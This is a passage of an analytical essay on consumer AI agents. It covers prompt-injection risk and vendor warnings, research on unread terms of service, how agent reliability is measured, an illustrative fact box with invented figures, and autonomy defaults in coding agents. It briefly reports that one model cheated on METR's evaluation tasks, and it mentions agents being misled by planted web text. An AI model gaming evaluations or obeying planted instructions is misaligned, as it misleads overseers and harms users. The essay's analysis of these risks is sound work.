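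OpenAI turned some of this advice into a feature. When it launched Atlas, it said the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching. The pause is better than a sentence on a help page because the user can't forget it, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that a person can look at a compromised agent's work and see nothing wrong.

### The case for warning people and releasing gradually

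Vendors have a serious argument for releasing agents before solving prompt injection. Nobody knows when a complete solution will arrive, and agents already save people time and may help those who find browsing difficult even more. Email has carried fraud and malware for decades, yet few people would give it up. If a vendor describes the danger fairly and keeps the early product away from the riskiest uses, adults can decide for themselves whether to use it.

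A staged release also makes the product safer. Anthropic said in *Piloting Claude in Chrome* that it wanted to address prompt injection and build safety measures before a wider release. It looked for trusted testers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose systems weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Anthropic's attack library now includes attacks it found by monitoring real use, which laboratory tests alone might have missed. Microsoft (2025) began with a limited preview in which the agent could visit only a curated list of sites unless the user approved others. Anthropic says it publishes its results partly "to help customers make informed deployment decisions".

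The argument is most convincing for the pilot, because those testers volunteered for an experiment and had little to lose. Their agreement probably came close to fully informed consent. The argument is weaker once Anthropic offers the extension on every paid plan, since a new subscriber may not realize that the tool exposes her to a security problem researchers are still working on. Google still describes its agent as experimental, but it tells ordinary users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

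Critics object that such warnings leave users with an engineering problem that they are the least able to solve. When OpenAI launched Atlas, Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be the user watching the agent at all times. *Why You Shouldn't Use Google's Chrome "Auto Browse" Agentic AI* criticises Google's pop-up for holding the user responsible for the AI's mistakes. The practical complaint is strong, whatever legal weight such a notice has. Unlike the vendor, the user can't retrain the model or inspect the classifier, and often can't see the planted text.

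The objection is weaker against advice to limit the agent's access. A user knows better than Google or Microsoft which of her accounts she could risk exposing, so it makes sense to ask her. But the vendor can still set most of the limits itself. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent doesn't use the browser's existing cookies and can't log into an account without the user's specific approval. Microsoft already keeps saved passwords, autofill data and wallet information away from Copilot. It could also automatically open a clean profile for the agent, so users wouldn't have to learn from a help page that they need one.

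## Whether people read and understand what they click to accept

A clear warning about the right risk can still fail in four ways. The user may never open the page it is on, open the page but not read it, read the warning but misunderstand it, or understand it but have no practical way to act on it. Researchers have studied these failures for years, mostly with software licences, privacy policies and phone apps. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one failure often does nothing for the others.

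### Opening the terms

The best evidence on whether people open the agreements they accept comes from software shoppers. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used records from US households that let a research company log every web page they visited. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the sites of 66 software companies that posted their licence agreements but didn't make anyone look at them. Of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, 55 included a look at the licence that lasted at least a second. Among the 3,534 visitors who began to pay, six (0.17%) opened it. A larger study of 90 companies, which Bakos and colleagues published in 2014, also found that one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence.

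These people were making real purchases, and nobody had asked them to think about contracts, so the result is more trustworthy than most survey results. But the researchers left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so the figures cover only optional links. For AI agents, they are therefore a better guide to whether users read a vendor's help page than to whether they read terms they must click to accept.

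### Opening without reading

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invented a social network called NameDrop and invited 543 undergraduates to join it. About three quarters took a "quick join" option that let them accept the privacy policy without seeing it. Nobody could skip the terms of service, so the experiment also shows what people do when the text is in front of them. The terms should have taken about 16 minutes to read. The students spent 51 seconds on average, half spent 14 seconds or less, and 93% agreed. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

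The same researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022), this time with terms that required users to give up a kidney. About 83% accepted. When the researchers asked participants what concerned them about the policies, four mentioned the kidney.

"Missed" may be too strong, because it would include anyone who noticed the clause but took it for a joke or didn't bother to comment. Participants also had little at stake, since they thought they were reviewing a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. The timings are stronger evidence that people didn't read the text, because half of the older group spent 32 seconds or less on 4,741 words.

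People also seem to overestimate how careful they are. In the older group, 78% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, but only 48% said they often or sometimes did this. A vendor therefore can't learn much by asking customers whether they read the warnings.

People probably click accept partly out of habit. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Fewer users agreed when the request was polite or the button labels made the choice sound voluntary. More agreed when the dialog looked more like a software licence, which suggests that years of licences they couldn't refuse had taught them to click through anything similar. Agents that frequently ask for permission may teach the same habit. If a dialog's appearance changes people's answers, a click on it is weak evidence that they considered the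 request.

### Reading without understanding

Android once showed users a list of an app's permissions just before they installed it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online in 2011 and watched another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed, although everyone in the group had installed apps.

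The online survey also tested comprehension. Each person saw three permission warnings, picked at random from eleven, and chose what each one would let an app do. Only 3% answered all three correctly. The test was demanding because some wrong answers differed from the right ones only in detail, such as whether an app that could read a calendar could also change it. In the laboratory interviews, by contrast, 24% showed a competent but imperfect understanding. The online sample was also unusual because everyone in it had tapped on an advertisement and finished a survey on their phone to get a free song.

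Still, the researchers themselves were wrong about one of the questions. They had assumed that permission to use the camera didn't cover the photo library, and later discovered that every app could view and edit the library without any permission. An accurate warning about the camera can therefore still leave an intelligent reader with a false idea of what the app can do. Anthropic's conflicting descriptions of Skip mode in Claude in Chrome cause a similar problem, and more careful reading wouldn't fix either one.

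### Understanding without being able to act

Even users who understood an Android permission screen could only accept everything on it or cancel the installation. They couldn't install an app but deny it access to their contacts. A fifth of participants in the laboratory study could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions, so the warnings did influence some decisions.

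Reading a licence doesn't necessarily change what people buy. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, examined the browsing records of software shoppers and found that people who read a licence were just as likely to buy the product when the licence was very one-sided. They may not have understood it, or they may have understood it but wanted the software anyway or expected competitors' terms to be no better. Browsing records can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first makes this a problem of information.

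Even when a dialog offers a real choice, its layout can steer people away from what they want. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested cookie dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group. They also remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. The regret is the more important finding because it suggests their clicks didn't express what they preferred.

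### Why skipping the terms can be reasonable

Users can't fairly be blamed for not reading everything they accept, because it would take too long. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor found that the policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, or about ten minutes of reading. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. At the time, people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

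The estimate is rough. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts of the sites people visited, so they extrapolated to a year. Their conclusion gives a different total, about 201 hours, without explaining the difference. The inputs date from 2005 to 2008. But even half the estimated time would be far more than anyone would spend reading privacy policies.

A person can also decide sensibly to skip a single document. Reading it pays only if

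*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a bad clause ever affects her, *L* is what she would lose, *r* is the chance that reading lets her avoid the loss, and *c* is the value of her reading time. McDonald and Cranor value leisure at $4.48 an hour, so ten minutes costs her about 75 cents. Suppose a clause has a one in 1,000 chance of costing her $500. Even if reading were certain to save her (*r* = 1), it would be worth only 50 cents. In practice *r* is usually well below 1, because she can't negotiate the terms and may not understand them.

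Shoppers' behaviour partly fits this account. Bakos and colleagues found that people were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. But the rates were tiny in every case, and people who skip every document can't tell which one is the exception worth ten minutes of reading.

This is a problem for the view that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent. A research volunteer who ignores a clear explanation could easily have listened to it. But a person who has time to read any one of her contracts doesn't have time to read them all, even though each vendor gives her an opportunity that looks fair by itself.

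The calculation changes when an agent can use someone's inbox and payment card. If the possible loss is $5,000, the same one in 1,000 chance makes ten minutes of reading worthwhile as long as *r* is at least 15%. Text that tells the user to use a separate browser profile might well reach that threshold, but a disclaimer that the agent can make mistakes almost certainly would not.

### Shorter texts and warning boxes

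To see whether simpler privacy notices would help, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the formats that experts recommend, as well as short warnings that listed only the least expected practices. They concluded that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior," in a passage that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine posted that year.

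Ben-Shahar was already a well-known critic of disclosure, so a reader might suspect him of finding what he wanted. He and Chilton worried about this too. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. That made it harder to adjust the argument to fit the results, though it couldn't guard against a poor choice of test. Ben-Shahar (2017) later told Congress that simplified privacy disclosures "will have no effect" on consumers' behaviour, a stronger claim than one experiment can establish.

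Other evidence is slightly more favourable to short texts. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a guide for businesses, lists shortening the terms and using simpler language among techniques with mixed evidence. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which some people saw a 451-word policy on the page and others only a link to it. Nearly 80% of those given the link ticked the box without opening the policy. Those shown the text spent close to a minute on it, enough time to read perhaps half.

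Users seem to pay some attention to a short text shown to them directly, but very little to one behind a link. This is a problem for layered warnings. The Behavioural Insights Team lists summaries that expand when clicked among the techniques with little or no supporting evidence. Layering can still work for agents, but vendors should assume most users will see only the first layer.

Ayres and Schwartz propose a more radical approach in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), giving up on the idea that consumers should read the whole contract. A company would find out what its customers expect the terms to say. It would then have to put any term worse than they expect in a warning box with a standard government border, listing the most important terms first. Terms that meet or exceed expectations would stay out so that the box doesn't fill up with trivia.

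Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result is evidence that the box would not inform people, since short lists of unexpected practices were among the things that failed in their experiment. But the proposal would also prevent a company from enforcing any unexpected, unfavourable term it left out of the box. This would protect even people who read nothing from such omitted terms, though not from those the company disclosed.

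The method would suit agents fairly well. A vendor could ask ordinary users what they think its agent can do, and would probably learn that few expect it to follow instructions on a stranger's web page. That risk would go at the top of the box. But a box that lists only surprises leaves out dangers people already expect, however serious. If most users came to expect agents to delete the wrong files now and then, the box would no longer warn them about it.

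Software could also read the terms for users. McDonald and Cranor describe P3P, a standard for writing privacy policies in a form that a browser could check against its user's preferences. Major browsers supported it, but most people never learned that it existed. A language model could now summarize an ordinary contract without any special format, so users would have much less to read. But they would have some reason to be wary if the model explaining an agent's terms came from the company that wrote them.

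### Whether a few careful readers protect everyone

According to one economic argument, most people don't need to read the terms. Schwartz and Wilde reasoned in 1979 that if enough buyers compare terms, a company that offers bad ones will lose their business. If the company can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, it has to offer good terms to everybody, including those who don't read them. American courts have used similar reasoning. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook upheld a restriction in a software licence partly because he trusted competition to protect buyers.

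A company gains from offering better terms only if enough buyers read the terms and would leave over bad ones. For example, a company might sell 1,000 copies of a program at $100 each and be able to offer a year of free support for $20 a copy, or $20,000 in total. If two buyers would notice the missing support and leave, omitting it costs the company at most $200 in lost sales. Support becomes worth offering only when about 200 of the 1,000 would leave. Bakos and colleagues used 20% of the price as the cost of support because software companies typically charged somewhat more than that for it. On this estimate, the market needed about 200 times as many readers as they found.

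They also checked whether shoppers learned about licences indirectly. Across 148,552 shopping sessions, three people visited a page about licence terms on any of 25 popular review and technology sites, and one of those pages was about a mock licence. This is strong evidence that the informed-minority argument did not hold for software licences in 2007. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the licences were bad, because a company may offer decent terms to protect its reputation.

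Felt and colleagues were more hopeful about Android. Five of the 25 participants in their laboratory study were aware of permissions and understood them reasonably well, and the researchers thought this minority might protect others by mentioning bad permissions in app reviews. That fraction is close to the number in the example above, but the sample was small.

For agents, the careful minority includes security researchers, who publish what they find. After Brave's team published the flaw in Comet, people who had never read Perplexity's documentation could learn about it from the press. Such publicity puts pressure on companies through their reputation more than through lost sales to people who read the terms, and it probably protects users better than the fine print ever did.

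However, autonomy settings undermine the original argument, which depends on companies being unable to treat careful and careless buyers differently. An agent's vendor can easily separate the two by offering a cautious mode to the few who look for it and leaving everyone else on the default. The informed users get what they want and have less reason to complain, so their care doesn't help the uninformed users.

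### What changes when the software acts after the click

Most of this research is older than AI agents, so its exact percentages shouldn't be applied to them. A person about to connect her bank account may read more carefully than a student joining an imaginary network. But in Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, most of the people who got a disclaimer didn't remember it, even though it was much shorter than a contract.

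The older findings apply best to the terms, the risk warning and the autonomy setting, which the vendor writes in advance. They apply least to the task instruction, because a user doesn't skip or skim a sentence she has just typed herself. If she writes "clear out my old mail" and loses her tax records, it is because she and the agent understood "old" differently. We can't learn how often that happens from studies of unread contracts.

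Agents also differ more fundamentally in what a user would need to understand. Someone who read the whole NameDrop contract would know everything she was agreeing to, including the kidney. A permission list is less complete, since it covers what an app can access but not what it will do, though the list stays the same after installation. An agent chooses many of its steps after the user's click, in response to pages and messages that neither she nor the vendor has seen, so she could read and understand all the documentation and still not know what the agent will do.

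This makes understanding more like a forecast, though still possible. A user can know that the agent may send mail without asking, that it sometimes misreads a request, and that text on a page can mislead it. Felt and colleagues' quiz could be adapted to check this. Before a user turns on a mode that lets the agent send messages unsupervised, the vendor could describe an ordinary situation and ask her whether the agent would stop for her approval. Unlike a ticked box, a wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding in time to correct it.

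Users also learn from experience, which licence holders rarely could, since few people ever run into the clause on warranty claims. Someone who uses an agent every day will soon see that it picks awkward flight times or archives too much, and she can adjust her instructions. This works best for frequent, minor errors. She learns very little from a year of uneventful use about a leak that happens once in ten thousand tasks, and that year may well make her more confident than she was when she first clicked to accept.

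## How to tell users how often an agent fails

Users can't learn much about an agent's rare mistakes from their own experience, so they need failure figures from someone else. Researchers and vendors publish plenty of figures, but "90% reliable" can mean several things, and many people find probabilities hard to use even when they know what a figure measures.

### Success once and success every time

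The simplest measure is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt. Software developers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes sense when a program can check the attempts and discard the bad ones. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed.

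Suppose an agent attempts the same booking *n* times in a test and succeeds *c* times. The usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If eight of ten attempts succeed, the single-attempt figure is 80%. With *k* = 3, pass@k is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any three must include a success, while pass^k is 47%. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. The lowest is the most relevant to someone who lets an agent buy her tickets, since she can't make three purchases and keep the best.

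*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both formulas assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Researchers can reset a test before each attempt, but a real inbox keeps any changes the agent made.

The result also depends on what counts as success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, counts an attempt as a success only if the agent produces the required effects and no wrong extra ones. An agent that books the right hotel but also signs the user up for a paid loyalty scheme would fail this test, though it might pass a looser one.

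Even a strict measure of reliability can leave a model's accuracy on a single attempt uncertain. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Based on that figure alone, the model's single-attempt accuracy could be as low as 62.5%, if it never got the other questions right, or as high as 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

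Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the roughly two years in which the models were released. One of their measures, consistency, is (2*p* − 1)² for a single task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. An agent that fails every time scores 1, so a high score doesn't show that an agent works well, but users of a consistent agent can at least learn which tasks not to give it. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. The study used only two benchmarks and one agent setup for each, so other products may behave differently.

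### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a model's reliability by the length of the tasks it can complete. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs for a task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

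An agent's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its numbers from METR's data file as of early October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had the longest horizons on the list, at about 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours. The estimates are also very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence intervals are 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and 27 to 170 minutes at 80%.

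METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) calculated that its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

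Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Choosing a hotel the user will like takes more judgment than most of the tasks behind the older figures, which have answers a program can check.

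Those older tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by sight. If the same gap held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes, and it would fail half the time on tasks of that length. This is only a rough guide to browser agents, since some read a page's text as well as its image.

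Evidence from real work also suggests caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Users also cannot assume that a shorter task is much safer to delegate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person thirty minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two.

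A user who wants to stop supervising an agent would probably want to know its 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure because measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. The best-known measure of agent reliability therefore stops at 80%, well below what most people would accept from software that can delete their email.

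### How small error rates add up

Booking a trip might take an agent thirty steps. If each step has a 98% chance of success and errors are independent, the chance that all thirty succeed is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

To raise this to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. The same calculation works for whole tasks. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks will complete eight in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

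For harms, it is easier to calculate the chance of escaping them all. If each exposure carries a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm in 100 exposures is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing harm each time it sends an email without asking, and it sends a hundred such emails in a year. A user who remembers only the 1% will badly underestimate her risk over the year, and one who adds up the hundred 1% chances will wrongly expect the harm to be certain.

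These sums assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Three attempts at one of these tasks would therefore all succeed at least a third of the time, compared with one time in eight if each attempt were an independent coin toss. In *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, the older model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded at 25% of tasks on one attempt and at 5% on all three. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have succeeded on all three attempts at about 1.6% of tasks.

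Whether mistakes are independent also affects how many users are harmed. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks and each user gives it 100 tasks. If the mistakes are independent, about 63% of users suffer at least one. If they all come from a fault that makes the agent fail on every task for one user in a hundred, 1% of users suffer 100 mistakes each and the rest suffer none. The vendor could report the same 1% error rate in both cases.

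Within one task, an early mistake can cause later ones. An agent that misreads the date of a conference may book the flight, the hotel and the car for the wrong week. When errors cluster like this, more trips are flawless than if errors were independent and equally frequent on average, but the results are worse when something goes wrong.

An agent fails less often if it can fix its own errors. If the agent in the thirty-step example notices and fixes half of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 2% to 1% per step, and the whole job succeeds 74% of the time. If it fixes nine out of ten, the job succeeds 94% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes much of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. However, an agent can't correct a wrong date after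 it has paid for a non-refundable ticket, or take back a message that someone has already read.

### Percentages, counts and words

Risk literacy is the ability to understand and use information about probabilities and harms. The Berlin Numeracy Test, which Cokely and colleagues published in 2012, measures it with four questions. One describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. The choir includes 100 men, and the other 500 people include 300 men. Test takers have to work out the probability that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir, which is 25% because 100 of the 400 men do. Across 21 studies with 5,336 participants, the test predicted how well people understood everyday risks about twice as well as earlier numeracy tests.

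Suppose that an agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, and that it marks 75% of the wrong ones as "uncertain", along with 10% of the correct ones. Few people could tell from these percentages how likely a marked booking is to be wrong. The example is easier to follow in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases out of a stated total. Out of 1,000 bookings, 20 are wrong, and the agent marks 15 of them. It also marks 98 of the 980 correct bookings. So 15 of the 113 marked bookings are wrong, or about one in eight. The user can also see that five wrong bookings go unmarked.

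Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solve Bayesian problems better with natural frequencies than with probabilities. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* gives their results as 48% correct with frequencies and 22% with probabilities. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a similar difference, with 38.8% of 438 answers correct for frequencies and 19.7% of 442 for percentages. The improvement was larger among 160 gynaecologists who had to work out what a positive mammogram meant. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of them were right when given only probabilities, and 87% were right after learning to translate these into natural frequencies. But some of that improvement may have come from the training, and a vendor's warning screen would provide only the frequencies.

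Most people get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong even when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of participants succeeded with frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In their own experiment, many participants translated the frequencies back into probabilities and got stuck. A vendor should therefore do the calculation itself and tell the user that about one in eight marked bookings is wrong.

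Verbal labels are worse than either kind of number. The European Union recommends terms such as "common" and "rare" for side effects in medicine leaflets, each defined as a range of frequencies. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, against 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the average estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. Even 2.1% is far above the EU's upper limit for "rare", which is one in 1,000.

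People also disagree with the official meanings. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, only 29% of participants matched a risk of one in 200 to the intended word, "uncommon", and 45% called it "common". The words seem to influence choices too. In *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis with 532 observations, words affected hypothetical decisions about taking a medicine more than numbers did, by 0.52 points on average.

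*What has been the impact of the Traditional Herbal Registration (THR) scheme* notes that the UK medicines regulator recommends printing a frequency word with the number. *Words or numbers?* found some evidence that adding the word weakens the number's effect, though only from one study and an unplanned analysis. For agents, it seems simplest to leave the word out. "Rarely" may not make people overestimate an agent's mistakes as it does side effects, because patients may be more anxious reading a leaflet than people are when trying a new browser feature.

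### A fact box for a travel-and-email agent

A fact box is a small table of a treatment's benefits and harms in numbers, usually beside the numbers for an alternative. In a trial that Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published in 2009, 68% of people who saw fact boxes for two heartburn drugs chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of people who saw the usual small print. This is a better result than Ben-Shahar and Chilton got from simplified privacy notices, possibly because the fact boxes helped people choose between two drugs, whereas a privacy notice usually describes one service that the reader has already decided to use.

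An agent's fact box should therefore compare options the user can choose between, such as two autonomy settings. Every figure in this example is invented.

| Invented figures | Agent asks before it pays, sends or deletes | Agent acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Of 1,000 trips: wrong booking, money lost | 4 | 15 |
| Of 1,000 trips: wrong booking, money refunded | 16 | 35 |
| Of 1,000 trips: agent gives up | 50 | 30 |
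| Of 1,000 trips: booked as asked | 930 | 920 |
| Of 1,000 email clear-outs: wanted mail lost for good | 1 | 5 |
| Of 1,000 emails sent: private information goes to the wrong person | 1 | 3 |
| User's own time per trip | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Of 100 people who each book 20 trips: lose money at least once | About 8 | About 26 |
| Test | Version 3.1, May 2026, 20,000 trials of each job | Version 3.1, May 2026, 20,000 trials of each job |

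The row for 20 trips gives the compounded risk of an error, assuming errors are independent, so the user doesn't have to calculate it. The row for her own time shows what she would gain from the riskier setting. Without that row, the box would show only one advantage of that setting, which is that the agent gives up less often.

The number of trials matters because the worst failures are rare. If a vendor ran 1,000 trials and saw one permanent loss of mail, the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to nearly 6 in 1,000. With 20,000 trials and 20 losses, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 1.5 in 1,000. The results in the left-hand column also depend on the people in the test. A user who approves prompts without reading them would get results closer to those in the right-hand column.

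### What the figures leave out

A box like this reports averages, which may be far from the rate for a particular user's task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of AI models, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run the models. Success rates for travel tasks probably vary as much. Someone who takes the same flight every month faces a different risk from someone who needs three connections and a wheelchair at each airport. High benchmark scores don't remove this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

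Failures vary even more in severity than in frequency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes severity as heavy-tailed, meaning most failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic. In the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues studied, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The example box has a similar weakness, since "money lost" could mean $40 or $4,000. A vendor could add the largest loss in its tests, but a user might still lose more.

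The box has no row for planted text, because published attack rates depend on which attacks the testers try. It also can't include a risk whose probability nobody knows.

Any figure will also go out of date. On OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours, the success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, so a box printed in March would have been badly wrong by October. Published figures can change even when the model doesn't. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A vendor should therefore put a date and a model version on its box and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. It should also alert existing users if a serious failure has become more common, even if the average has improved, because a new version can book more trips correctly and still lose more mail.

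## How default settings decide how much autonomy an agent gets

A fact box comparing two autonomy settings helps users who are choosing between them, but many users never choose, and their agent runs in whatever mode the vendor picked. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, from one where the agent asks permission before most actions to one where it rarely asks. Customers who had never changed the setting got a more autonomous agent without choosing it.

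### Why people keep the default

Psychologists give three main reasons why people stay with a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it, and many people take it as a recommendation from someone who knows the product. It also becomes the reference point for judging the alternatives. A user who starts in a mode that requires approval for every action may see automatic approval as giving up control, while one who starts with automatic approval may see the prompts as lost time.

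*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from 55 studies with 73,675 participants. People were more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

The effect of defaults varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and in two, significantly fewer people took the option when it was the default. Chance explained only about 2% of this variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that effort mattered, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. These explanations are tentative because two coders judged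 each study's likely mechanism from its design.

The search for studies ended in May 2017, so the 27 points can't be applied directly to AI agents. But an autonomy setting is part of a consumer product, and users probably assume that the company that chose it understands the risks. Defaults have tended to work well under those conditions.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants donated when donating was the default and 42% did when not donating was the default. In a third group, which had no default and had to choose, 79% donated. This suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the "no" default kept some of them from doing so. A vendor could similarly learn how much autonomy its customers want by making them pick a mode when they first open the product. A new user wouldn't know much about the agent, so her choice would be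 fairly weak consent, but it would still be better evidence of what she wants than a setting she has never looked at.

### What coding agents do without asking

The table compares Claude Code's old and new defaults with the default in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Product and default | Runs without asking | Needs the user's approval | Most permissive mode |
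|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual (built-in default until August 2026) | Reading files | Most file edits, commands and network use | Bypass permissions |
| Claude Code, Auto (default since then) | Anything that a second AI model, the classifier, doesn't block | A few cases, such as actions the user has said she wants to be asked about | Bypass permissions |
| Codex, Auto (as of June 2026) | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder, with no network access | Edits outside the folder; network access | Full access, also called "yolo" |

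Codex and Claude Code use "Auto" for different arrangements. Codex confines the agent to a folder and asks the user before letting it go further. Claude Code lets the agent go further and has a classifier decide whether each step is acceptable. Codex has a similar feature, called auto-review, but the user must turn it on. A developer who switches products could easily assume that "Auto" means the same thing in both.

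Both companies make their most permissive mode hard to enter by accident. A Claude Code user has to enable it when she starts the program, for example by typing an option containing the words "dangerously skip permissions". The first time, Anthropic asks her in a dialog to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If she refuses, the program closes, and if she accepts, she doesn't see the dialog in later sessions. OpenAI's documentation marks full access "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended", although the name "yolo" makes light of the danger.

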